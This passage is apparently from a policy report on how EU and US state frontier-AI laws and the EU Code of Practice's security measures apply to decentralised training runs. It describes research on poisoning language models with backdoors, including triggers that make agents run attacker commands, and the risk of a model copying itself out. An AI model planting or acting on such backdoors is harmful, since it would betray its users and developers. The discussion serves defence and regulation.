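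The guidelines mention control of the weights in one footnote, which says it may be an important factor when it is unclear whether the original provider or a customer has modified a model, for instance because the customer fine-tuned it through the provider's website. For a downloaded model, this points to the person who downloaded it.

### The three American state laws

The state laws closely resemble one another. The California Legislature passed the first, *Senate Bill No. 53*, in 2025. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* came next. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) was enacted in July 2026. Illinois was the first state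 to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the security duty | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
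| Revenue threshold | None | More than $500 million in the previous year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Security duty | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | Publish and follow a framework that covers securing unreleased weights | Same, described "in detail" | Same as California, with a yearly audit |
| Groups without legal form | "Other body" | "Person" not defined in the Act | "Group of persons acting in concert" | "Group of persons acting in concert" |
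| Start of security duty | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, when developers must start filing disclosure statements and protecting whistleblowers. The requirements for audits and for a safety framework, which contains the security clause, start a year later.

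All three laws distinguish a "frontier developer", who trains a model above the computing threshold, from a "large frontier developer", who also exceeds the revenue threshold. A smaller developer still has to publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but it need not publish a framework or describe its security. In California and New York, the attorney general's civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. New York originally defined a large developer by computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue test instead and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The change probably helped low-income open projects more than an explicit open-source exemption would have, because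 a project can benefit whatever its licence.

A nonprofit organisation can be a developer in all three states. Under the New York and Illinois definitions, a "person" may be a corporation, an association, a committee or any other "nongovernmental organization". That last phrase suggests that state bodies are not covered, and a public university might try to rely on it. New York also excludes Empire AI, a consortium of research institutions that shares a computing centre, and accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. A university in another state would not benefit from the exclusion for colleges and universities. The Act applies to models developed "in whole or in part" in New York, and one contributor's machine in Brooklyn might be enough to meet that condition.

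In New York and Illinois, a large developer must renew its disclosure statement whenever "ownership of the frontier model is transferred", and a privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more in the company. A developer whose model has no owner would still have to file, although the drafters evidently assumed that somebody owns the model. It would never have a transfer to report.

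### Whose computing power counts

In the EU, the threshold applies to all the computing power used to train a model, whoever supplied it. If 200 contributors each supply 6 × 10^22 operations, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the model is above the threshold, although each contributor supplied only half a per cent of the total. Under the guidelines, when a developer averages several sets of weights, the computing power used to produce all of them also counts. This covers runs that use DiLoCo or similar methods.

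How to count rejected work is less clear. In Covenant-72B, the software used updates from about 17 of the 24 participants who submitted them in an average round. Suppose a much larger run with the same proportions took 8 × 10^24 operations, counting only the updates it used. Counting every update would bring the total to more than 1.1 × 10^25, assuming that each took equal work, and the permitted 30 per cent margin of error is too small to cover the difference. The guidelines include all computing power that contributed to a model's capabilities, which seems to leave out discarded updates. But when a developer generates 100 pieces of training text and keeps the best ten, the guidelines count the work behind all 100, because the developer needed them to choose the ten. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to updates.

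The guidelines generally count the computing power used to generate training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. In projects like INTELLECT-2, contributors mostly generate attempts at problems. An open project that published all its attempts might therefore count only a fraction of its work, while a company doing the same work privately would count everything. The stated reason for this exception is that developers cannot easily distinguish public synthetic data from other public data. That hardly applies to a project that made the data itself, so the European Commission may not have intended this result.

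A coordinator can estimate the total training compute in advance even if it cannot know who will join. It normally chooses the number of parameters and training tokens before the run starts, and the guidelines accept the formula 6 × parameters × tokens for models of this type. An individual contributor can make the same calculation if the plans are public.

The state laws are less clear, and their different wording could decide who is covered. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or initiated its training, and who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of computing power. A contributor who supplies half a per cent of the computing power has not used 10^26 operations. A coordinator could argue that it has not either, because the machines belong to other people. That argument is stronger for a coordinator that only publishes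 software for volunteers to run than for one that pays contributors and tells their machines what to do. The second is in a similar position to a company that rents machines in a data centre, which plainly uses them.

The Illinois General Assembly left out the words about the computing power the person has used. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with enough computing power. This clearly covers a coordinator who starts a large enough run, even on borrowed machines. It might also cover each contributor, because contributors do train the model. Most would have too little revenue to be classed as large frontier developers, but a big technology company that lent a few machines to a community project could be. A court would probably avoid that result by treating the run's organiser as the one who trains the model.

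### Applying the definitions to three projects

If a consortium of ten universities uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model on a public supercomputer and then publishes it, the coordinating university is usually the provider under the AI Act and would have to secure the model before release. Under the American state laws, the same university probably counts as having initiated the training. Large research universities often take in well over $500 million a year, so it could be a large frontier developer, although none of the laws specifies whether "gross revenues" includes research grants or hospital income.

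The ten universities could change this outcome by setting up a separate nonprofit to run the project. The revenue test also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning persons that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. If no member controls the nonprofit, the members' revenue may not count. The universities could then train the same model on the same machine without having to publish a security framework in any of the three states. Under the AI Act, the nonprofit could plausibly count as the provider, and the security duty would remain.

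The provider is easier to identify in a coordinated run such as Covenant-72B, at least in the EU. Covenant AI chose the data, directed the training and published the weights, so it would be the provider. Contributors helped to develop the model but did not place it on the market under their own names. Covenant AI also initiated the training, but its revenue would be far below the threshold in the state laws.

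If a wealthier coordinator organized such a run, the model would still be unreleased while dozens of contributors had copies, whether "unreleased" means unpublished or undeployed. All three state laws exclude from "deployment" any sharing whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The coordinator would therefore have to describe in its framework how it protects weights on machines it does not own.

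The hardest case is a training run with open membership and no legal entity. Suppose several programmers publish training software under pseudonyms, anyone can join, and the software automatically uploads the finished weights to a file-sharing network. The AI Act's term "other body" is broad enough to include an informal group, and the guidelines accept that a collaborative can be a provider. The programmers who launched the run could also be providers, because they set it up and arranged for the model's release. But the model may carry no organisation's name, and the group may have no commercial activity, so a lawyer could dispute whether either is a provider.

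In New York and Illinois, the participants might count as a "group of persons acting in concert". Sharing one goal and running the same software looks like concerted action, even among strangers, although someone who joined for an afternoon has a good argument for being excluded. In California, the result would depend on how a court read the word "person". The participants would currently have no security duty in any of the three states unless the group earned more than $500 million a year, so shared projects' low income protects them from these laws much more reliably than their lack of a legal form.

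### The Ooki DAO case

In CFTC v. Ooki DAO, a case about trading software rather than AI, a federal court in California rejected a version of the idea that a regulator has nobody to sue when a project has no legal entity.

The company bZeroX built software for trading with borrowed cryptocurrency. In 2021 it handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which holders of a particular token could vote on how to run and change the software. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives trading, sued the DAO in 2022 for offering illegal trades and failing to register. The CFTC alleged that the founders had hoped decentralisation would put the business beyond enforcement. Because the DAO had no office or officers, the CFTC delivered the court papers through the help box on the DAO's website and a post on its online forum.

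In December 2022 the judge held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association. California law recognises such an association when a group shares a common purpose and acts under a common name, and fairness requires treating the group as an entity. In June 2023 the court ordered the DAO to pay about $644,000, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

This was a default judgment. The court accepted the CFTC's account because the DAO never appeared to defend itself, which limits the judgment's value as a precedent. The judge did hear objections from several cryptocurrency groups and investors to how the CFTC served the papers and to its treatment of the DAO as an entity. But nobody contested the violations themselves, and the judgment was against the organisation, not individual token holders.

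By analogy, a shared training run with a name, a website and a common aim could also be an association. The analogy is strongest if contributors vote on the training plan or receive tokens that give them a share in the result. It is weaker if they only lend processors and have no say, since they would be more like suppliers than members. An association has duties under an AI law only if that law covers associations. The New York and Illinois definitions expressly include them, so lack of incorporation would be a poor defence in those states.

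The case shows that a project without a legal entity can still have a duty-holder, but it does not make the duty easy to carry out. The CFTC sought a penalty for trades that had already happened. A security rule requires somebody to protect the weights during training, and a court cannot supply a security team by declaring seventy strangers to be one association.

### Enforcement in the EU so far

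According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a fine or any other enforcement decision about an open-weight or jointly developed model. Its guidance on consortia still seems limited to the single example from July 2025. Four months without a decision is weak evidence of leniency, particularly as every shared training run to date has been far too small to trigger the security duty.

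The Commission can ask a provider for information, evaluate its model, require it to reduce risks or recall the model, and impose fines. If a large shared training run took place, the Commission would probably begin by asking for information, because it assesses consortia case by case and would need to find out who coordinated the work.

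## The EU security measures applied to a training run with many contributors

On 29 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act. One set covered safety and security, including protection against physical, human and AI-related risks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The coordinator of a shared run above the EU's threshold could expect similar questions.

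Appendix 4 of the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter is the best guide to what a good answer would contain, because it lists concrete measures. Signing the Code is voluntary, and none of the four companies behind the recent shared runs is on the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). But the Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, so a provider that ignores it will probably have to explain how its own measures compare.

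### A hypothetical run with 50 contributors

Suppose that 50 independent contributors train a model with 300 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. The run would take about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU's threshold. Each contributor would supply 4 × 10^23 operations, nearly as many as it took to train Covenant-72B, and would need roughly 50 of Nvidia's B200 chips for 100 days. Most contributors would therefore be universities or companies, not hobbyists. Suppose also that the coordinator is a company that has signed the Code and counts as the model's provider, and that the model is better than any that people can already download. The Code's security commitment would then apply until the model is released.

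Measure 6.1 requires the coordinator's Security Goal to name insiders and "non-state external threats" among the attackers. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter describes these external threats as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the target organisation.

Such a group can get access by joining a run that is open to anyone. Renting 50 chips at $4 per chip per hour costs $4,800 for a day, which is long enough to download the 600-gigabyte model. Taking part for all 100 days would cost $480,000, still within the group's budget. Security planning for an open run with full copies therefore has to treat anyone with enough money to join as a possible insider threat.

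The table shows whether the main measures work in four arrangements. "Contracts" means that a measure works only if contributors agree to carry it out. "Technology" means that it works only with different technical means. "Coordinator only" means that it works only for the coordinator's own staff and machines. The table assumes ordinary machines, except in the row on confidential computing. The last column assumes an arrangement like Pluralis-8B's, in which anyone can join but only the coordinator has the first and last groups of layers and the full set of checkpoints.

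| Measure | Single company | Approved contributors, full copies | Open membership, full copies | Open membership, split weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registry of devices storing weights | Unchanged | Contracts | Cannot work | Technology |
| Alerts on copying to unmanaged devices | Unchanged | Contracts | Cannot work | Technology |
| Encryption during transfer | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
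| Encryption in storage | Unchanged | Contracts | Cannot work | Coordinator only |
| Confidential computing | Unchanged | Technology | Technology | Technology |
| Restricted access to data centres | Unchanged | Contracts | Cannot work | Coordinator only |
| Limits on who can reach the weights | Unchanged | Contracts | Cannot work | Technology |
| Background checks | Unchanged | Contracts | Cannot work | Coordinator only |
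| Checks of training data | Unchanged | Unchanged, but not enough | Unchanged, but not enough | Unchanged, but not enough |
| External security reviews | Unchanged | Contracts | Coordinator only | Coordinator only |
| Incident response | Unchanged | Contracts | Coordinator only | Coordinator only |

### Keeping track of the copies

The first measure in Appendix 4.2 is a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the weights. A company can compile one from its own records. With approved contributors, the coordinator can log each download but needs the contributors to report backups and replacement disks, which a contract can require. At eight chips per machine, the registry would list about 350 machines, which is manageable. With open membership, the coordinator can list accounts but cannot find out where a participant keeps a second copy.

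Pluralis has published the closest equivalent. Avraham and colleagues say its admission service keeps a lasting record of each contributor's account and machines, including the part of the model assigned to each machine. A separate program, the Health Monitor, regularly records which machines are active, so the company can later reconstruct who was in the run and when. But this is a register of participating machines, and a machine that has left may still have its part of the model on disk.

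The next measure is to control access on every device that stores weights and to raise an alert when somebody copies them to an "unmanaged" device. In a full-copy run, the coordinator manages none of the contributors' machines, so copying the weights to each new contributor would set off the alert. A contract can require contributors to manage their machines to an agreed standard and pass any alerts to the coordinator. This helps against a contributor's careless employee but is less useful against a dishonest contributor, whose administrators could switch the alerts off.

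Encrypting weights in transit works the same way in every arrangement. Appendix 4.2 also calls for encrypting stored weights, as appropriate, with the keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that protects keys from theft. This stops someone who steals the disk from reading the weights, but it doesn't stop the contributor, whose machine has to decrypt them for training. Decrypting only into temporary memory, another listed measure, has the same weakness.

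A shared run also has to protect the updates that contributors send, although Appendix 4 does not mention them. According to Lidin and colleagues, participants in Covenant-72B uploaded their updates to online storage whose location was visible to everyone on the network, and supplied the credentials for reading them. Someone with an old checkpoint and all the later updates that the software used can calculate the current model without downloading it. This did not matter much for Covenant-72B, because the company published intermediate checkpoints. In the hypothetical run, an expelled contributor could keep reconstructing the latest model unless the coordinator changed the keys to the updates after each departure.

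Confidential computing could solve several of these problems. It uses hardware that hides the weights from the machine's owner, even during computation, and can prove this to the coordinator. The coordinator could then send weights only to machines that provided this proof, so it would know which machines had them, and a contributor could not easily copy them elsewhere. The Code calls for this measure only "as appropriate". For a company training in its own guarded building, it is an extra layer of protection, but in an open run where participants hold full copies of the weights, it is the only listed measure that could keep the weights hidden from them. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, so the coordinator of such a run could hardly treat the measure as optional. No shared training run of this kind seems to have published an account of using it.

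### Guarding sites and checking people

Under the Code, signatories should restrict physical access to data centres to the staff who need it, and regularly inspect the sites for unauthorised people or devices. Many of the 50 contributors would probably rent space in professional data centres that already have guards. The coordinator can require these measures by contract and pay for inspections. If each site takes two days, one round takes 100 working days, which is expensive but feasible. If membership is open and the coordinator does not know the sites' addresses, it cannot have them inspected.

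A consortium that uses one computing centre, as BigScience did for BLOOM, avoids the problem. There seems to be no published account of how BigScience vetted the people who had access to BLOOM's weights before release.

Under Appendix 4.3, only the people and software that need access to the weights should have it. They must use multi-factor authentication, such as a password and a code from a phone, and the signatory must review who has access at least every six months. The Code sets no limit on the number of people. If each of the 50 contributors has five administrators, 250 outsiders can reach the weights, and the coordinator has to rely on the contributors to name them and keep the number down.

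Six months is also a long interval for a 100-day run, since the coordinator could comply without ever reviewing the list. The short-lived credentials that Pluralis used suit such a run better because they expire on their own. Machines in that system also check one another's credentials when they connect, so an outsider cannot get around the admission service by contacting a contributor directly. But a credential identifies an account and a machine and does not show how many people use them.

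Background checks are harder to adapt. Appendix 4.4 applies them to "employees and contractors" who have, or might reasonably get, read or write access to unreleased weights. A university that volunteers is arguably neither, but its administrators have the access that makes the checks worthwhile, and signatories are supposed to interpret the chapter's measures in light of their purpose. The coordinator could require each contributor to check its own staff, but this would not work for anonymous contributors. The checks would also vary with national employment and privacy law, and the coordinator would mostly have to trust the results.

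Splitting the weights among contributors protects against theft more than sabotage. A contributor with only one group of layers cannot run the full model, so there is less reason to check whether they might steal it. They can still send false results or alter their own layers. A coordinator who dropped background checks because nobody could read the whole model would need some other protection against sabotage.

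### Sabotage, reviews and incidents

Appendix 4.4 lists one measure to reduce the risk of sabotage, which is to check the training data for signs of tampering. This check works unchanged if the coordinator prepares the data. In Covenant-72B, the company converted all the text into tokens in advance and put it in online storage, and participants downloaded their shares from there. The coordinator of the hypothetical run could inspect the prepared files just as any company could.

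The check is less effective in a shared run, because a contributor can submit a harmful update without tampering with the data. Covenant AI therefore tested the updates as well. Its software measured whether each update improved the model more on the contributor's assigned data than on other data, and gave the contributor a negative score if it helped more on the other data. It also scaled the updates so that no unusually large one could dominate the average. These tests catch contributors who copy others or skip the work, but they were not designed to find a carefully hidden flaw. Pluralis let only its own machines merge the weights, mainly so that an unreliable contributor could not disrupt the process. This also prevented contributors from altering the merged result directly.

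The Code treats the model itself as a possible insider and calls for sandboxes, which isolate a model from the rest of the computer, to reduce the risk that it copies itself out. Sandboxes matter little during initial training, when the model only processes text, but they matter more during reinforcement learning if contributors let the model run code or use tools on their own machines. The coordinator can include a sandbox in its software, but a contributor who controls the machine can remove it.

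External security reviews are easy for the coordinator's own systems, and outsiders can inspect its training software if the code is public. Reviewing 50 contributors takes contracts and money, and reviewing only a sample may miss the weak ones. If five of the 50 have poor security and reviewers visit ten at random, they have a 31 per cent chance of missing all five. Contributors who depend on the coordinator for payment could not serve as one another's independent reviewers, because the glossary requires such reviewers to have no financial or operational dependence on the signatory. None of the shared projects described here appears to have published an external review of its contributors' security.

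For incident response, Appendix 4.5 requires intrusion-detection tools on all networks and devices, and a security team to handle alerts. Approved contributors could install the tools or connect their existing ones to the coordinator's team. In an open run, the coordinator can monitor the network but not the machines. Pluralis's Health Monitor compared the machines in the network with the admission records and could alert staff if a machine appeared without permission or worked on the wrong part of the model. But Avraham and colleagues describe the contributors' machines as hardware that the operator "neither owns nor can control", and the monitor would not detect a participant copying a file to another disk.

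The Code also requires a signatory to send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. If a contributor takes three weeks to mention a break-in, the coordinator can meet this deadline and still report the theft almost a month after it happened. A contract should therefore give contributors their own deadline, perhaps 24 hours. It should also specify when their permission to hold the weights ends. The Code defines theft of weights partly by whether the person was authorised, and it is unclear whether someone who downloads a checkpoint legitimately and keeps it after leaving is still authorised.

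### How far Measure 6.2 reaches

Measure 6.2 allows a signatory to deviate from a listed measure, for example because of its "organisational context and digital infrastructure", as long as the alternative achieves the same objective. This suits a shared run well when other means can achieve that objective. For instance, if machines proved that they ran confidential computing, the coordinator could use those proofs as its registry.

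Split weights are harder to reconcile with the measures. One objective is to prevent unauthorised copying of weights to unmanaged devices, and a contributor can easily copy the layers on their own machine, so the arrangement fails if the objective is read literally. But one group of layers is useless alone, and the transformations proposed by Long and colleagues would stop an attacker from combining groups copied at different times. The overhead seems acceptable. When the model is answering users, a transformation every 30 seconds adds 3 per cent to the response time and 10 per cent to the memory needed on each graphics processor.

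The AI Office could reasonably accept this, because the objective is to keep a dangerous model from getting out, and an attacker with mismatched pieces would not have such a model. The coordinator would still have to show that nobody could collect every piece at the same moment. It would also have to protect its own full set of checkpoints in the usual ways. No regulator appears to have ruled on such a substitute.

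The coordinator of an open full-copy run probably cannot satisfy the measures by declaring that everyone who joins is authorised, even though most of the objectives in Appendix 4.2 concern *unauthorised* access or copying. Appendix 4.3 limits authorisation to people who need access, and the Security Goal has to cover insiders, who have access by definition. If anyone with enough chips can get the weights, the coordinator has given up the protection that the measures were meant to provide. No alternative currently seems able to restore that protection on ordinary machines, so Measure 6.2 does not help.

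The chapter lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports to the AI Office, but it does not lower the security objectives. Every signatory has to justify its deviations in a Model Report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. In a shared run, that may be months after the contributors received the weights. The signatory must also finalise a framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, but the framework only has to describe the planned security in general terms. A sensible coordinator would discuss any unusual substitute measure with the AI Office before training begins.

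A coordinator could also decline to sign the Code and show by other means that its cybersecurity is adequate. The European Commission accepts this in principle. xAI, for example, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove compliance with its other duties through "alternative adequate means". The coordinator would then be free from the wording of Appendix 4 but would still need a way to keep the weights of an open run from a thief who joins it.

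Measure 6.2 also allows signatories to introduce security measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. The hypothetical run could start with open membership, then switch to approved contributors only before the model overtakes the best downloadable one. If the switch came 60 per cent of the way through, someone who left with the checkpoint would need another 8 × 10^24 operations to finish the training, more than 16 times as many as Covenant-72B used. The coordinator would have to hide later updates from people who had left, because they could use those updates to calculate the newer weights.

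If 20 of the 50 contributors refused the new terms or lacked the right hardware, the remaining 30 would need 67 days instead of 40 to finish. Staging also leaves the open phase exposed to sabotage.

Another option is to keep the last stage of training private. Covenant AI did its final fine-tuning offline, on 14.8 billion tokens, just over 1 per cent of the number used in the main run. This protects the finished version, but every contributor still has the model from just before that stage and can fine-tune it themselves.

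### Many contributors and anonymous contributors

Anonymity causes some failures that are easy to blame on the number of contributors. Comparing the hypothetical run with two others helps separate the two causes. In the first, the 50 contributors are universities that have given their names and signed contracts. In the second, the coordinator shares the full weights with a single anonymous contributor.

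The 50 universities can carry out every measure in the table, including listing their devices, checking their staff, admitting inspectors and reporting break-ins. They would rely on contracts for some of their protection, as a company that trains in a rented data centre does. The single anonymous contributor is enough to defeat the registry, the inspections and the background checks, and the coordinator would not know whom to sue after a leak.

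Having more contributors makes security more expensive and leaks more likely. Suppose a run has 50 contributors whose risks are independent, and the coordinator wants no more than a 5 per cent chance that any of them leaks the weights during the run. Each contributor must then keep its own risk to about 0.1 per cent, whereas a single holder could allow the full 5 per cent. Having more contributors also makes the contracts harder to enforce. In a full-copy run, all contributors have identical weights after each round, so a leaked file cannot be traced to one of them, and the coordinator could be unable to prove who broke the agreement even if it knows every contributor's name.

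When a training run has many anonymous contributors, the coordinator cannot be sure how many people are involved. Fifty accounts might belong to only five people. This matters most when the model's weights are split among contributors, because one person with several accounts could gather several pieces.

The measures can work without publicly naming contributors. A coordinator could run background checks on contributors and sign contracts with them, but list them publicly only by nickname, as INTELLECT-1's acknowledgements list some contributors. Pluralis's system provides weaker control, since it can bar an account that misbehaves without necessarily knowing the user's legal name. Control over an account is enough to remove a participant from the run, but not to inspect their premises or recover weights they have copied.

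## Protecting a training run whose contributors are not trusted

A coordinator that cannot inspect a contributor's premises can still check the work the contributor returns. Most available techniques do this, so they protect the integrity of the training run. They do not stop a contributor who does honest work from keeping a copy of the weights. Protecting confidentiality requires different technology, chiefly confidential computing.

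### How little data a backdoor needs

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a certain trigger appears in its input, so ordinary tests usually miss it. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data, which means slipping harmful examples into it. Researchers used to assume that this took a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

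Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

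The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The results behind the figure of 250 documents are narrow. Gibberish is easy to teach a model and of limited use to an attacker. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. In a separate experiment, additional clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The hypothetical run with 50 contributors would use 42 times as many tokens as were used to train their largest model.

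*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, tested directly whether a backdoor survives later training. The models had up to 4 billion parameters and were pretrained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They were then trained, using only clean data, to act as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking piece of text, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the test requests. With a rare string as the trigger, it did so for 10.5 per cent. Both figures rose with model size. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on capability tests, averaging 58.5 against 58.3 per cent at the largest size.

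But 0.1 per cent was about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 in a test of one model, the rare-string trigger worked for only 1.4 per cent of requests. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than had reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. A useful backdoor therefore seems to take much more poisoned data than a simple one, at least in small models.

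A contributor to a shared run can poison it more easily than an outsider, who has to get documents into the public data. In the hypothetical run, each contributor processes 220 billion tokens and could swap in any text. The coordinator would average that contributor's update with 49 others, which would weaken the effect, but nobody seems to have measured how much poison would still be enough. Splitting the weights does not remove the danger, because Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, planted a backdoor while controlling only one middle part of a split model, and it still worked in 60 per cent of cases after safety training.

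Honest contributors can also train on poisoned data without knowing it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how attackers could add text to websites they do not own through features that let the public post. Such text could reach any developer who trains on the open web, including a company training a model on its own.

### Combining updates so that a few bad ones do little harm

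In a full-copy run, the software normally averages everyone's updates. A single contributor can move an average as far as they like by sending an extreme value. Suppose that four honest contributors send updates of 0.06, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.14 for one weight, and a fifth sends 10.00:

| Rule | Four honest updates | With the bad update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.0975 | 2.078 |
| Median (the middle value) | 0.095 | 0.10 |

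The bad update makes the mean more than 20 times too large but barely changes the median. The median stays between 0.09 and 0.10 whatever the fifth contributor sends. But if three of the five contributors are malicious, they can set the median to any value.

Rules of this kind are called robust aggregation. The final calculation takes little extra computing, but the coordinator needs each update separately, whereas a mean needs only a running total. A bigger drawback is that these rules suppress differences between honest contributors' updates. If only one of the five contributors has Welsh text, its update may be the only one that improves the model's Welsh, and the median will mostly discard it. Giving all contributors a similar mixture of data reduces this problem.

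Robust aggregation is good at stopping crude sabotage but weaker against a patient attacker whose updates stay within the range of honest updates and push slightly in the same direction each round. An update from a contributor who has trained on a little poisoned text may look ordinary, because most of the update comes from normal training.

The method also assumes that most participants are honest, usually counting each account as one participant. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) describes a protocol and tests it by training a small language model with almost half of the participants malicious. The protocol includes a partial defence against attackers who join under many names, which relies on their limited computing power. In the hypothetical run, each fake contributor would need about $4,800 of rented chips a day, so matching the 50 honest contributors would cost around $240,000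 a day. That is a real obstacle, but the professional attackers whom the EU's Code of Practice tells developers to plan for could afford it for about four days.

A split model needs a different check because machines pass on intermediate results for the next group of layers to use. One corrupt result can spoil everything after it, and an honest machine further along may then look like the culprit. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, all from Pluralis, put trusted verifier machines between the groups:

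1. During a warm-up with only honest machines, the verifiers record a running average of the results that pass between the groups.
2. Once the run opens, they compare each machine's results with that average, using four statistical measures.
3. A machine whose results are too far away gets a strike, and the network bans it after five. A hundred clean steps remove a strike, while an extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban.
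4. A verifier that flags a machine also warns the verifiers further along, so that they do not blame the machines that received its output.

The verifiers can run on ordinary processors and do not repeat the training work, but all traffic has to pass through them. The method requires that fewer than half the machines in each group be malicious and that honest parties run the first and last groups, as Pluralis did in its own run. The team tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and more than 75 kinds of attack. Detection was generally accurate, with few false alarms, but some weak attacks got through.

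Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks they miss do little damage to training. That holds for the threat they considered, an attacker trying to disrupt the run. But someone planting a backdoor wants the training to succeed, so a normal training error is not evidence that the model is free of backdoors.

### Re-running a sample of the work

The coordinator can also repeat some of a contributor's work on a trusted machine and compare the results. If the contributor was assigned data to train on, this check shows any substantial departure from that assignment, so it can catch someone who secretly added poisoned text or did no work.

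Checking everything would mean doing the whole run twice, so the coordinator checks a random fraction *p*. A contributor who cheats *n* times is caught at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the coordinator checks 5 per cent of submissions, a contributor who cheats 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of being caught, and one who cheats 60 times has a 95 per cent chance. Someone who cheats once has a 95 per cent chance of going undetected. In the hypothetical run, checking 5 per cent would take 10^24 operations, about twice as many as it took to train Covenant-72B. The coordinator would need trusted machines with as much computing power as two and a half contributors.

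Sampling works best when cheating is a way to save money. Suppose a contributor earns $110 for a batch of work that costs $100 to do, and has left a deposit *D* that it loses if the coordinator catches it. Honest work earns $10. Faking the batch, at almost no cost, earns on average

0.95 × $110 − 0.05 × *D*.

This is less than $10 if the deposit is above $1,890, about 17 times the payment for a batch. A large deposit keeps out volunteers who have processors but no spare cash. More frequent checks would allow a smaller one.

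Deposits are much less useful against sabotage, since a rich attacker can accept losing them and return under a new name. Dolatabadi and colleagues also object that some attacks can damage training within a few steps, before a random check is likely to find them. If the damage is obvious, the coordinator can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but it has no reason to do so if the attack goes unnoticed.

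### The checks in INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 shows how quickly contributions can be checked when the work suits it. Contributors in that run generated attempts at mathematics and coding problems, and a trusted cluster updated the model's weights. A validator can check an answer up to 100 times faster than the contributor generated it, because a language model has to write an answer one token at a time, while a validator can process the finished answer all at once.

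The main check used a method called TOPLOC. As the contributor's machine generated text, it recorded a compact summary of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A trusted validator then ran the finished text through the correct model and recalculated those values. According to *TOPLOC* (2025), the summary keeps only the largest values, and the validator accepts it if the differences stay below set thresholds. Some tolerance is necessary because different chips round numbers differently, but the check can still reveal that a contributor has used an altered model or a less precise version of the right one that takes less computation.

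Contributors could cheat in other ways, and *INTELLECT-2* describes a check for most of them:

- A contributor might write the text with a small model and run the large one only to produce the summaries, so validators also checked whether the chosen tokens fitted the large model's probabilities.
- It might stop early to save money. An answer had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop marker to which the model gave a probability above 10 per cent.
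- It might pick easy problems, so a formula based on the machine's address and the training step determined which ones it received.
- It might send absurd scores or broken files, and validators rejected values outside set limits and files that the training software could not read.

Producing the summaries slowed contributors down by about 1 per cent. Validators checked only random parts of the submitted data and typically finished within a minute. If they rejected a file, the contributor lost its deposit and its place in the run.

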